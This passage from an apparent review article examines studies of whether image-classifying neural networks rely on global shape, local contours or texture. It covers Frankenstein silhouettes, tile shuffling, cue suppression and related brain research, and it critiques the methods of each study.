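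This is better evidence than the 2018 scrambling because it used 360 figures and introduced far fewer new corners. But a single cut leaves even larger pieces whole. The horse's head is still on its neck at one end of its back, which may be enough to pick one animal out of nine. The result shows that the networks didn't need the whole body to fit together, but it doesn't show whether they used the arrangement of neighbouring parts.

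Equal accuracy also does not rule out a small effect. With 360 figures in each version, a network's accuracy would have to fall by roughly five percentage points for the drop to be clearly distinguishable from chance variation.

### Upside-down animals

Baker (2022) posted the raw data as *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape*; the published article's title uses "configural" instead of "holistic". Holistic processing means perceiving something as a whole rather than as a set of separate features. Psychologists often test for it by turning pictures upside down, and Baker and Elder did this with all three versions of their silhouettes.

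The test comes from research on faces. In 1969, Robert Yin found that inversion made faces harder to recognize but had little effect on houses and airplanes (*Investigating the Time Course of Part-Based and Holistic Processing in Face Perception*). He proposed that people process upright faces holistically and that inversion disrupts this. Two later findings support his explanation. *Stimulus-Specific Individual Differences in Holistic Perception of Mooney Faces* cites evidence that inverting a single facial feature, such as a nose, doesn't lower accuracy. People also recognize a feature better within a whole face than by itself, but *Importance of the Inverted Control in Measuring Holistic Face Processing* reports that this advantage averages about zero when the face is upside down.

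If people recognize a horse partly by how its body fits together, turning it upside down should remove that help as well as disturb the local features. Inversion should do less harm to a Frankenstein horse, which has no familiar arrangement to lose. People showed this pattern, but inversion lowered the networks' accuracy equally for whole animals and Frankensteins. According to Samet, it lowered the networks' accuracy even more than people's.

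The size of the human effect depends on how one measures it. Suppose, as an invented example, that people name 85% of whole animals when upright and 60% when inverted, and 65% of Frankensteins when upright and 50% when inverted. Inversion then lowers accuracy by 25 points for whole animals and 15 for Frankensteins. But guessing among nine animals gives about 11%, so the Frankenstein scores have less room to fall. As a share of the score above guessing, the losses are 34% and 28%, which are much closer. The same problem affects any comparison between scores that start at different levels.

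A drop in performance under inversion is also not enough to show holistic processing. *A Review and Clarification of the Terms "holistic," "configural," and "relational"* classes inversion as an indirect measure, because it makes ordinary objects harder to recognize too. Samet cites recent work by Christian Gerlach that found large inversion effects even for objects that seem to need little or no holistic processing. The networks in Baker and Elder's study are another example, since inversion hurt their performance badly but mirroring half the animal didn't. Local features can easily explain this, because a network trained on upright photographs has seen ears pointing left and right but few pointing down. Evidence of holistic processing would therefore be a larger drop from inverting a whole animal than from inverting a half-reversed one, and the networks didn't show this.

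### Animals that the cut hardly changes

Doshi and colleagues make two objections to the Frankenstein method. Mirroring half of a symmetric shape, such as an owl seen from the front, leaves it unchanged, and black-and-white silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

The first objection also applies when only one half of the shape, upper or lower, is symmetric. Suppose an animal's front and hind legs look alike, so the lower half is unchanged when mirrored. Mirroring the upper half then gives the same figure as mirroring the entire animal, which is a normal animal facing the other way. The lower halves of many four-legged animals are fairly close to symmetric when seen from the side. The Frankenstein horse is wrong mainly because its hocks bend the wrong way for the direction it faces.

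The closest thing to a reply is in Samet's thesis. Samet sorted animals by how much the alteration affected people. In a recognition task with nine possible answers, accuracy dropped by 23 to 50% in the "strong" group, with an average of 33.9%. In the "weak" group the average drop was 1.4%, and some animals were very slightly easier to recognize as Frankensteins. The method evidently works well for some silhouettes and hardly at all for others. The true gap between the groups is probably somewhat smaller, since choosing animals for their extreme scores also selects for chance variation.

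Symmetry can't explain why people did worse than networks on the same Frankensteins, but it could hide a modest effect in the networks. If half the figures barely changed and a network lost six points on the rest, its overall score would fall by only three points. Testing networks on the strong group alone would address this. The second objection, about silhouettes, is harder to answer with this method. Doshi and colleagues' object anagrams use painted pictures instead.

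### 685 objects and eight networks

Jarvers and Neumann ran a larger test in *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* (2023). They took 685 photographs from PASCAL VOC rather than picking silhouettes by hand. In this collection, people have marked the pixels that belong to each object. Each photograph they used had one clearly visible object from one of 20 categories.

A program made four altered versions of each photograph. The first kept the object and replaced the background with white. The second was a black silhouette. For the third, called a Frankenstein, the program cut the silhouette at the height of its centre of mass and mirrored the lower half. For the fourth, the serrated silhouette, it widened the boundary into a band five pixels across and filled the band with smoothed random noise, which gave an irregular edge instead of the regular saw-teeth used in 2018.

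The eight networks were AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, the ResNet trained on repainted images, CORnet-S, a vision transformer and BagNet-17, whose units each take input from at most 17 by 17 pixels. Jarvers and Neumann mapped each network's top label to one of the 20 categories, so "magpie" counted as "bird". Labels with no matching category, such as "envelope", counted as wrong.

With this scoring, the chance level differs between networks. A network that named a random kind of bird every time would score 11.8%, because 81 of the 685 objects were birds, while one that always named a fish would score zero, because the collection has no fish. To find each network's chance level, Jarvers and Neumann shuffled its answers among the images 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled answers did as well as the real ones.

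| Network | Silhouettes | Frankensteins | Serrated silhouettes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, VGG-19 | above chance | above chance | at chance |
| GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, ResNet trained on repainted images, CORnet-S | above chance | above chance | above chance |
| Vision transformer | above chance | above chance | above chance |
| BagNet-17 | at chance | at chance | at chance |

All eight networks did best on the original photographs, slightly worse without the background and far worse on all three kinds of silhouette. They also did worse on silhouettes than the networks in Baker and Elder's study. Jarvers and Neumann attribute this to less carefully chosen figures and stricter scoring.

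AlexNet and VGG-19 behaved as the local contour feature hypothesis predicts. For VGG-19, this repeats the 2018 result with over 100 times as many figures and a different kind of edge damage. The original result is therefore much less likely to have depended on the six objects or the exact form of the saw-teeth, though ragged noise may also look like fur.

### What this does to the general claim

Baker and colleagues wrote in 2018 about deep convolutional networks in general, but four of the convolutional networks in the table recognized some serrated silhouettes, so their answers can't have depended entirely on the fine detail of the edge. The claim that networks fail once the edge becomes rough is false for these four, at least for this degree of roughness.

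Jarvers and Neumann offer two explanations for this result. The networks may have combined information from distant parts of the contour, or they may have used local contour features larger than the five-pixel noise, so the result doesn't show that they used global shape. The later layers of a deep network could average out the raggedness, as coarse filters may have done with the small corners on circles.

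Jarvers and Neumann doubt that this is the whole explanation, because CORnet-S is shallower than VGG-19 and its filters span less of the image, yet it passed the test that VGG-19 failed. Their argument is partly convincing, but the span of a network's filters only limits what information it can use. VGG-19 could have had filters wide enough to average out the noise but learned to give them little weight.

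A network might also use a figure's overall proportions. An airplane seen from the side is long and low, and a bottle is tall and narrow. Mirroring half of the figure or roughening its edge changes these proportions little, so a network that used them could score above chance on both kinds of image. It would then be using more than local contours, but not the arrangement of parts.

A network could fall from 30% on whole silhouettes to 15% on Frankensteins and still be above chance. Jarvers and Neumann's test against chance therefore can't establish their conclusion that the mirroring didn't affect the networks. That would require comparing the two scores directly. The symmetry objection also applies more strongly here than to Baker and Elder's animals, since PASCAL VOC includes bottles and television screens.

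BagNet-17's failure is surprising because it is the one network whose design restricts it to small patches. If small contour fragments were enough to classify silhouettes, it should have done well on both silhouettes and Frankensteins. But a 17-pixel-wide patch of a black silhouette usually contains only black, only white or a single, nearly straight edge. The contour features that VGG-19 used may well have been longer than 17 pixels. Jarvers and Neumann also consider that domain shift may have affected BagNet-17 more.

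Elder was the journal editor for *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* and Baker was one of its reviewers, so the researchers whose claim the paper qualifies had a chance to correct any misreading of their work.

Networks trained to recognize faces are a stronger exception. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* reports that two such networks, an Inception and a ResNet, detected changes in the layout of a face as well as changes to its features. This contradicts the claim that convolutional networks in general can't register arrangement, but not the narrower claim that networks trained to name objects don't, since the shape of an ear or a wheel is often enough to identify an object. All faces have the same parts in roughly the same order, so the distances between the parts are more useful for telling them apart.

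### Silhouettes inside the networks

Jarvers and Neumann also looked for shape information that a network might hold in its earlier layers and then discard. They used the method Singer and colleagues had used for drawings to check whether objects that a layer represented similarly in photographs were also represented similarly as silhouettes. Such a match suggests the layer uses something that silhouettes preserve.

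In most layers of AlexNet and VGG-19, photographs did not reliably match any kind of silhouette. In the last layers, the match rose above chance for plain silhouettes and Frankensteins, which is consistent with the labels the networks gave. For serrated silhouettes, AlexNet showed a match in its second to fourth convolutional layers but not in later ones. The network may have carried some coarse shape information in those layers and then discarded it.

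GoogLeNet showed no match in its first two pooling layers and a match for all three kinds of silhouette in every later layer. The two ResNets and CORnet-S showed a match for all three in their third block of layers. Some of these matches disappeared in the fourth block and returned in the final layer. In BagNet-17, the only match for serrated silhouettes came after the layer that averages over all positions. Jarvers and Neumann give this result little weight, because averaging removes differences in position and can make images seem more alike than they are.

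The results for the vision transformer are difficult to interpret. In some of its middle layers, even an object on a white background no longer matched the original photograph, and in the final layer the match for silhouettes fell to zero. Jarvers and Neumann suggest that the large white areas may have disturbed the network's attention mechanism, by which each image patch draws on information from all the others. The network still classified silhouettes better than chance, so a layer can carry usable information about them without passing this test.

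From these patterns, Jarvers and Neumann conclude that AlexNet and VGG-19 represent only local shape, while GoogLeNet and the ResNets represent shape on a somewhat larger scale. They suggest that the networks' design explains the difference. GoogLeNet passes the same input through filters of several sizes in parallel, and a ResNet adds each block's input back to its output. Either design lets a network compare one place in the image with its surroundings, which the researchers liken to a few steps of recurrent processing. BagNet-17 has the same depth as ResNet-50 but much narrower filters, and none of its blocks showed the match for serrated silhouettes.

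This is suggestive, but proportions could again account for much of the match. Jarvers and Neumann removed the most obvious differences by centring the objects and making them similar in size, but an airplane and a bottle still fill different parts of the picture, whether they appear as photographs, Frankensteins or serrated silhouettes. The networks that matched all three kinds also showed no systematic difference between plain silhouettes and Frankensteins, which would be expected if they represented proportions but not how the halves fit together.

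### The waves in an animal's outline

Frankenstein silhouettes change the relation between a figure's two halves all at once. In a 2024 study that treated outlines as sums of waves, Baker and colleagues found a way to change the arrangement at one scale while leaving the rest of the contour unchanged.

Each wave in such a sum has an amplitude, which is its height, and a phase, which determines where along the contour its crests fall. For a simple blob, the distance *r* from the centre to the edge at each angle θ might be:

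*r* = 1 + 0.2 cos 2θ + 0.2 cos 3θ

The crests of both waves coincide at θ = 0 and produce one large bump, where *r* is 1.4. Shifting the second wave by a quarter of its cycle gives the blob two equal bumps instead, where *r* is about 1.33. Both blobs have the same amplitudes, so their contours are equally wavy at each scale. Only the phase differs, and this changes where the bumps are, so phase carries much of the information about arrangement.

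Baker and colleagues had 68 people, ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT and SWIN, sort animal silhouettes into nine categories. They kept the waves that make up each outline up to a certain frequency and altered those above it, using several cutoffs. One method removed the higher waves, which left a smooth outline. Another kept their amplitudes but randomized their phases, which left an outline with a natural amount of detail in the wrong places.

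People did slightly worse with random phases than with the waves removed, while the networks did significantly better. The networks may have done poorly on very smooth outlines because real animals don't have them. Baker and colleagues tested this explanation with a third method, which used random phases and the same typical amplitudes for every animal. The outlines again had a realistic amount of detail, but the detail gave no information about the animal.

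The networks did better on these outlines than on the smooth ones, so smoothness had been part of the problem. The transformers still did worse than when each animal kept its own amplitudes, so they must have gained some information from how wavy an animal's outline was at each scale, even when the waves were out of place. Baker and colleagues compare this information to texture. They report no such advantage from an animal's own amplitudes for ResNet-50, so its improvement may have come entirely from the more realistic outlines.

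This may help explain the transformers' Frankenstein results. Mirroring half of an animal moves the finer waves in its outline but otherwise leaves them much the same. The change would have little effect on an observer that measured waviness but a large effect on one that depended on phase. The study didn't test Frankensteins, so the connection is only plausible.

### Brain responses to Frankensteins

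If people recognize animals by how their parts are arranged, some part of the brain should respond differently to a whole animal than to its Frankenstein. Samet tested this with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. Participants looked at a fixation cross while two kinds of picture alternated every half second.

The alternation makes differences between the two kinds easy to find. If the brain responds to both in the same way, its activity repeats twice per second. Any part of the response that differs between them repeats only once per second, so it appears in the recording at one cycle per second and at odd multiples of this, such as three. Samet analysed these two frequencies at electrodes over the back of the head and over the left and right temples.

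In the first experiment, with data from 32 people, whole animals alternated with computer-generated shapes that had the same curvature statistics as real animals but didn't look like anything in particular. The brain responded clearly to the difference, and the response at one cycle per second was strongest over the right temple. When the animals were upside down, this response fell to the level of the background noise, while the response at three cycles per second remained. The visual system is evidently sensitive to more than local curvature. As Samet acknowledges, part of the response may arise because the animals were more familiar than the synthetic shapes.

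Frankensteins are a fairer comparison, because they still look like animals. This experiment, with data from 30 people, alternated whole animals with their Frankensteins. Samet tested the strong and weak groups separately, both upright and upside down, and found no significant differences in response between conditions in an analysis of variance. Samet then tested each condition against the background noise at each of the three sites and both frequencies. One of these 24 tests was significant (*p* = 0.046), for upright animals from the strong group over the right temple.

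At the usual threshold of 0.05, 24 tests would produce about one false positive on average, even if the brain responded identically to Frankensteins and whole animals. The study's single positive result is more credible because it occurred for the condition and site where the hypothesis most clearly predicted one, but it is still a reason to repeat the experiment rather than a firm finding.

In *The Contribution of Configural Shape to Object Recognition*, a conference abstract on the same research, Samet, Kahlon and colleagues (2025) make stronger claims than the thesis supports. They write that inversion abolished the response, that the response occurred only for animals in the strong group, and that this establishes its role in perceiving configural shape. But a response that passes the threshold in one condition and not in another hasn't necessarily changed, and the analysis that compared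 the conditions directly found no significant effect of inversion or group.

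## Photographs cut into tiles and shuffled

Networks are rarely trained on silhouettes or outlines, which makes their failures on such pictures hard to interpret. The jigsaw test uses ordinary photographs instead. A program cuts each photograph into an *n* by *n* grid, shuffles the tiles and gives the result to a network. If the network classifies shuffled photographs about as well as intact ones, it doesn't need the tiles to be in their proper places. Researchers can run the test on tens of thousands of images because nobody has to draw them. The drawback is that every tile keeps its texture and colour as well as its contours.

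### What survives at each grid size

Take a photograph 224 pixels wide and a local contour feature, such as the tip of an ear, that fits in a square 20 pixels wide. The square can start at any of 205 positions across the image (224 − 20 + 1). In a 2 by 2 grid, each tile is 112 pixels wide, so the square fits inside a tile at 93 positions, or 186 for the two tiles together. This is 91% of the 205. The same holds from top to bottom, so the share of all positions that avoid the cuts is 0.91 × 0.91, or about 82%. For a feature *f* pixels wide, the share is:

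((224 − *n*(*f* − 1)) / (224 − *f* + 1))²

It is zero if the tiles are narrower than the feature.

| Grid | Tile width in pixels | 10-pixel feature | 20-pixel feature | 40-pixel feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 by 2 | 112 | 92% | 82% | 62% |
| 3 by 3 | about 75 | 84% | 66% | 33% |
| 4 by 4 | 56 | 76% | 52% | 14% |
| 6 by 6 | about 37 | 63% | 29% | 0% |
| 8 by 8 | 28 | 50% | 12% | 0% |

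A coarse grid moves most 20-pixel contour features intact, while a fine grid cuts through most of them. A network that used these features and ignored their arrangement would do well at 2 by 2 and badly at 8 by 8, so we could not conclude from its failure at 8 by 8 that it relied on arrangement.

The cuts also add false edges, because each seam joins parts of the photograph that don't belong together. An *n* by *n* grid has 2(*n* − 1) seams running across the whole picture. At 8 by 8 there are 14, with a total length 3.5 times the picture's perimeter. A network may mistake these seams for part of an object with a lattice, much as VGG-19 may have mistaken saw-teeth for fur.

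Coarse grids, by contrast, may not scramble the object much. One of the 24 possible orders of a 2 by 2 grid is the original picture, and an object that lies inside a single tile stays whole wherever the tile goes. In a 3 by 3 grid, the middle tile holds the centre of the photograph, where an animal's face often is.

### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

*Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) gives an early set of figures by grid size. Zhang and Zhu tested whether networks rely more on shape after adversarial training, which uses images that a program has altered very slightly, in whatever way most misleads the network. They started with copies of ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on Caltech-256, which has 257 categories. Because adversarial training lowers accuracy on normal photographs, they also included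 a control network that was underfitted, meaning it was trained in the ordinary way but to a similarly low accuracy.

The scores for shuffled photographs count only the images that each network classified correctly when they were intact.

| Training | Intact | 2 by 2 | 4 by 4 | 8 by 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 83.3% | 84.8% | 51.5% | 10.8% |
| Ordinary, underfitted | 69.0% | 75.6% | 33.4% | 6.0% |
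| Adversarial, small alterations | 79.1% | 78.1% | 35.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, larger alterations | 66.4% | 58.1% | 20.1% | 7.7% |

The ordinary network's scores follow the 20-pixel column of the previous table very closely, probably by coincidence, since accuracy needn't fall at the same rate as the number of surviving features. On Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures are only 64 pixels wide before enlargement, the ordinary network scored 66.7%, 24.9% and 4.5%.

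Zhang and Zhu conclude that adversarially trained networks depend more on shape, because shuffling lowers their accuracy more. Underfitting accounts for part of this. On photographs cut into a 4 by 4 grid and shuffled, the underfitted network scored 18 points below the ordinary network, and the network trained on larger alterations scored 31 points below. The remaining difference could come from larger local features. On blurred photographs, an adversarially trained network scored 71.1% and the ordinary one 15.8%. On photographs reduced to fine detail, they scored 3.6% and 16.5%. The adversarially trained network evidently used coarser features, and a 4 by 4 grid leaves a 40-pixel feature intact much less often than a 20-pixel one. The network could therefore lose more accuracy even if it ignored the arrangement of parts.

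At a larger scale, *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that adversarially trained networks also do better than standard ones on silhouettes and repainted images. Coarser local features would explain this result too.

### Transformers come with their own grid

A vision transformer starts by cutting the photograph into tiles, typically a 14 by 14 grid of patches 16 pixels wide, and gives each patch a code for its position. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) shuffled ImageNet photographs and found that a family of transformers called DeiT kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks did. A transformer trained without position codes still classified reasonably well, and tolerated shuffling better than one with the codes.

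Accuracy peaked at 196 tiles rather than falling steadily as the tiles got smaller, because at that size the cuts followed the borders of the transformer's patches and left each patch intact. As *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) points out, shuffling the patches is equivalent to shuffling the position codes. For a convolutional network, the same shuffle adds 26 seams and cuts through every feature wider than 16 pixels. This makes comparing the two kinds of network unfair at this grid, and to a lesser degree at 2 by 2, where the cuts also follow patch borders.

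The meaning of "grid size" differs between papers, which makes the results easy to misread. Naseer and colleagues count all the tiles, and *TransMix* (2021) uses the same scale. A grid size of 1 then means an intact picture, and 196 means that every patch can move. Other researchers count the tiles along one side, so a grid size of 4 can mean either four tiles or sixteen.

Naseer and colleagues attribute the transformers' tolerance of shuffling to their ability to adjust which patches they use. They also found that transformers classified cue-conflict images by shape rather than texture more often than similar convolutional networks did. If those shape classifications depended on how an object's parts are arranged, shuffling should have reduced the transformers' accuracy more than it did. The two results are easier to reconcile if many of the "shape" answers came from individual pieces of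 contour. When the researchers trained DeiT networks only on repainted photographs, shuffling reduced their accuracy about as much as it did for a ResNet-50 with the same training.

### Texture survives the cuts too

A tile from a zebra's flank has the same stripes wherever it is placed, so the accuracy a network keeps after shuffling may come from texture rather than contours. Geirhos and colleagues note that convolutional networks can classify "texturised" images in which the global shape is completely gone, and BagNet labels most ImageNet images correctly from small patches that contain both texture and contours. Shuffling alone can show that a network classifies images without the tiles' original arrangement, but not that it relies on contours. The scrambled silhouettes of 2018 were a better test of contour use because a black figure has no texture.

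To separate the cues in photographs, Burgert and colleagues shuffled the tiles and smoothed away the texture. A ResNet-50 kept almost none of its accuracy on these images. It did better when they shuffled the tiles and removed the colour instead, leaving the texture in place. Texture therefore contributes a good deal to the accuracy that remains after shuffling, although smoothing may also have removed some faint contours.

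### Suppressing one cue at a time

In their main experiment, Burgert and colleagues altered only one cue in each photograph. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, smoothing surfaces but keeping strong edges. To suppress colour, they converted the photographs to grey. To suppress shape, they shuffled tiles, treating a 3 by 3 grid as suppressing global shape and a 6 by 6 grid as suppressing local shape.

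The experiment tested networks and 20 people on 800 photographs, 50 in each of 16 everyday categories. Most were the ones a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. Each person saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. They then chose one of the 16 category names or a "not clear" button. The names were in plain text to avoid the silhouette icons used in the cue-conflict experiment.

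The table shows what share of their original accuracy people and some of the networks kept. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, but the second had longer and more varied training.

| | Shuffled 3 by 3 | Shuffled 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
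| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP (transformer trained with captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Smoothing the texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth, while the 6 by 6 shuffle reduced it by nearly three quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude from this contrast that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape. The modern ResNet-50 kept more than twice as much accuracy as the basic one after the 6 by 6 shuffle, so the dependence isn't built into the architecture. CLIP's results were the closest to people's overall.

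The gap between people and the best networks depends partly on the scoring. A network's answer counted as correct only if the right category received more than half of the total probability. When the researchers scored each network's top choice instead, ConvNeXtV2 kept 74.8% of its accuracy at 6 by 6, almost the same as people, and the basic ResNet-50 kept 36.1%.

### People tolerate shuffled photographs

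People kept more of their accuracy than any network did at both grid sizes. This reverses the 2018 result, where scrambling the parts of silhouettes lowered people's accuracy far more than VGG-19's.

The two results are compatible. A shuffled photograph of a dog still shows fur, a nose and perhaps a whole eye, while a scrambled silhouette shows only pieces of outline. The participants who saw the photographs also only had to choose among 16 names, whereas the students in 2018 had no list. The basic ResNet-50 lost little at 3 by 3, where most 20-pixel features survive, and a great deal at 6 by 6, where most don't, as we would expect from a network that relied on local features.

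The human scores raise a problem for the method. If the loss of accuracy measures how much an observer relies on a cue, people rely on global shape less than any of the networks do, which contradicts almost everything known about how people perceive silhouettes. More plausibly, people use the arrangement of parts when they have it and manage without it when other cues are good enough. A small loss shows that a cue is replaceable, not that the observer ignores it. Similarly, ConvNeXtV2 keeps 95% of its accuracy at 3 by 3 but may still use global shape on intact photographs.

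### How much of the loss comes from the seams

Burgert and colleagues checked the effect of the false edges by copying the seams from a shuffled photograph onto the intact photograph as lines two pixels wide.

| Share of accuracy kept | Seams only, 4 by 4 | Shuffled, 4 by 4 | Seams only, 8 by 8 | Shuffled, 8 by 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 81% | 55% | 54% | 7% |
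| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 84% | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 96% | 86% | 91% | 35% |

They point out that shuffling always did more harm than the seams alone, so the seams can't explain the whole effect. But the seams can explain a lot of it. Alone, they caused about half of the basic ResNet-50's loss at 8 by 8, and 13 of the 16 points the modern one lost at 4 by 4. The lines also interrupt some real contours, so this control doesn't completely isolate the effect of the false edges.

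Familiarity with seams may explain much of the difference between networks. Many modern training recipes include CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, so the network often sees straight, meaningless edges during training. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such techniques resemble shuffling, and the settings they list suggest that this matters. The five networks with a CutMix setting of 1.0 kept between 61% and 73% of their accuracy at 6 by 6, while the five with a lower setting or no CutMix kept between 22% and 44%. The networks differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that CutMix caused the gap, but familiarity with seams is a simpler explanation than a shift from local to global shape. Training the same network with and without CutMix would test it.

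### Whether the 6 by 6 shuffle isolates local shape

Burgert and colleagues measured how much their alterations changed texture and shape in 800 photographs, using scores where 1 means no change. The bilateral filter lowered the texture score to 0.52 and the shape score to 0.80. The 6 by 6 shuffle lowered the shape score to 0.18 but left the texture score at 1.00.

The shape score compares edges at the same positions in the two pictures. If a tile moves, its edges no longer match, even when every contour inside it is intact. The score therefore doesn't show whether shuffling destroyed local contours or only moved them, and the experiment depends on that difference to separate local from global shape. The texture score measures how much fine detail the picture contains, so it doesn't detect the loss of a pattern larger than a tile, such as the spots on a giraffe. The study's "local shape"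 may therefore include coarse texture.

The alterations also differ in strength. The filter removed about half of the measured texture, while shuffling removed over four fifths of the measured shape. In the 2026 study of blurring and grid distortion, matching the strength of the alterations was enough to switch the result from shape to texture. The mismatch is therefore a serious objection to the claim that networks depend on local shape more than on texture.

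A narrower, safer conclusion is that the basic ResNet-50 can do without most of the fine surface detail that the filter removes, but depends heavily on structure that usually fits inside a 75-pixel tile and often does not fit inside a 37-pixel one. This structure could be a curve, a corner, a coarse pattern, or two neighbouring parts such as an eye and a nose. All of these are more local than the whole outline, so the result is compatible with the local contour feature hypothesis but also with other explanations.

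### Other categories and other kinds of image

The relative importance of texture and shape also depends on the categories. On the 1,000 ImageNet categories, Burgert and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with smoothed texture and 24% with a 6 by 6 shuffle. Smoothing reduced accuracy more than it had with 16 broad categories, probably because texture helps separate similar things such as breeds of dog. Still, shuffling reduced accuracy more than smoothing did for 88% of the categories. The exceptions included corn, zebras, guacamole and stone walls, which have a distinctive surface in almost every tile.

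They then trained ResNet-50s on medical and aerial images. Medical networks depended more on colour, which carries a lot of diagnostic information in images of skin or stained tissue, although results varied between datasets. Aerial networks depended most on texture, perhaps because farmland and housing look like patterns from above. Shuffling hurt the performance of both kinds less than that of networks trained on everyday photographs. The same architecture can therefore depend on different cues, based on what distinguishes the categories.

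### Resisting new textures without noticing the arrangement

If a network doesn't use texture, it is tempting to assume that it uses global shape. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, tested this with a different way of scrambling photographs. A program starts from random noise and adjusts it until certain statistics match those of the photograph. The statistics come from the layers of a VGG network. For each pair of features *i* and *j* in a layer, the program multiplies their values at every position *p* and adds up the results:

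*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₚ *F*ᵢ(*p*) × *F*ⱼ(*p*)

The sum records how often two features occur together but not where, so shuffling the positions doesn't change it. A picture of an owl made this way has many feathers and eyes, but they don't form an owl. Unlike tile shuffling, the method leaves no straight seams.

The test shows a photograph with two scrambled versions of it, and the observer picks the odd one out. Guessing would be correct 33% of the time. A network's choice was the picture whose final-layer activity differed most from that of the other two. The 32 human participants saw the pictures for 800 milliseconds. Occasionally two real photographs, one mirrored, appeared with one scrambled picture, which discouraged people from simply looking for the real photograph.

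| | Odd one out | Shape answers on cue-conflict images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 85.5% | |
| ResNet-50 | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-50 trained only on repainted images | 52.6% | highest of the models tested |
| ViT-S | 70.9% | 37.7% |
| ViT-B | 54.8% | 43.1% |
| ViT-L | 68.5% | 53.8% |
| ViT-B trained to fill in hidden patches | 93.7% | |

The ResNet-50 trained on repainted images gave the most shape answers when shape and texture conflicted, yet it was worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 at detecting that an object had been cut up and shuffled. Wen and colleagues suggest that it had learned to rely on local details that remain after repainting. In their maps of which pixels most affected such a network, the sensitive area for an owl was often little more than an eye.

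The test is biased because the program makes the scrambled pictures match the original in the features of a convolutional network. A network with similar features should therefore have trouble telling the three pictures apart, almost by construction, while people don't have this disadvantage. A network could also pass by detecting traces of the synthesis process rather than a broken object, which may partly explain why the ViT-B that learned to fill in hidden patches did better than people.

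Wen and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with an extra scrambled category for each ordinary one, so that it had to tell an owl from a scrambled owl. Its score on the odd-one-out test rose to 98.6%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs, so an ordinary convolutional architecture can learn to detect this kind of scrambling. But the researchers added the scores for "owl" and "scrambled owl" together when they tested how well the network named objects, so it could detect the arrangement without using it to decide that the object was an owl. Its accuracy on repainted photographs didn't improve, at 24.9% compared with 26.1% before. When they instead added repainted images to the ordinary training photographs, that accuracy doubled, but the odd-one-out score rose only to 73.3%. Resistance to new textures and sensitivity to arrangement seem to be largely separate abilities.

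### Texture-like responses in the visual cortex

People find the odd one out far more reliably than most networks. Yet Akshay Jagadeesh and Justin Gardner reported in 2022 that the human visual cortex represents objects in a texture-like way, rather than responding mainly to whole, properly arranged objects. *Texture and object representation for human visual perception*, Jagadeesh's 2022 dissertation, which Gardner supervised, suggests that the cortex extracts a large set of complex features, and that attention and the demands of the task then select and combine them.

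*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* supports a similar view with recordings from monkeys. The researchers varied the shape, texture and pose of unfamiliar objects and recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the object recognition pathway. The cells responded to both shape and texture, but their activity gave more accurate information about texture. When the researchers used this activity to decide which of two objects matched a third, the resulting choices favoured the object with the same texture about as strongly as those of artificial networks did. They suggest that further processing, perhaps in later areas, turns these features into the perception of an object.

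People can also sometimes categorize objects from texture alone. In *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization*, participants saw pictures that matched only the texture statistics of a photograph and chose between two categories. Even with the simplest of these pictures, they did better than chance for some objects, particularly when the objects were natural and shown in colour, and when the categories were broad.

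Brains and networks may be better compared by how they use their features, since these findings make it too simple to say that brains represent shape and networks represent texture. An ordinary classification network passes its last features to a single layer of weighted sums, which only has to produce a label. A person can use the same kind of information for whatever the task requires, including finding the picture in which the owl is in one piece.

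The texture-like account doesn't fit every stage of the pathway equally well, however. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, researchers used neurons' responses to guide two image generators, one that tended to produce textures and one that tended to produce objects. The balance shifted gradually towards the object generator at later stages of the pathway. The generators also differed in architecture and training, so the researchers couldn't tell which difference between them the neurons were responding to.

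## How architecture and training data decide what a network uses

Changing the training was enough to make Wen and colleagues' ResNet-50 detect scrambled objects, but it may achieve less with other architectures. Architectures differ in how much of the image a single unit can cover and in how the last layers handle position, and both can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

### How much of the picture a unit covers

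Each layer widens the receptive field by an amount that depends on its own filters and on how far earlier layers have shrunk the map. Suppose layer *l* has filters *k*ₗ units wide and moves them *s*ₗ units at a time, a distance called the stride. Starting from *r*₀ = 1, the width of the receptive field in pixels is:

*r*ₗ = *r*ₗ₋₁ + (*k*ₗ − 1) × *s*₁ × *s*₂ × ... × *s*ₗ₋₁

A filter three units wide reaches one unit to each side of its center, so it widens the receptive field by two steps. Each step's length in pixels is the product of the earlier layers' strides.

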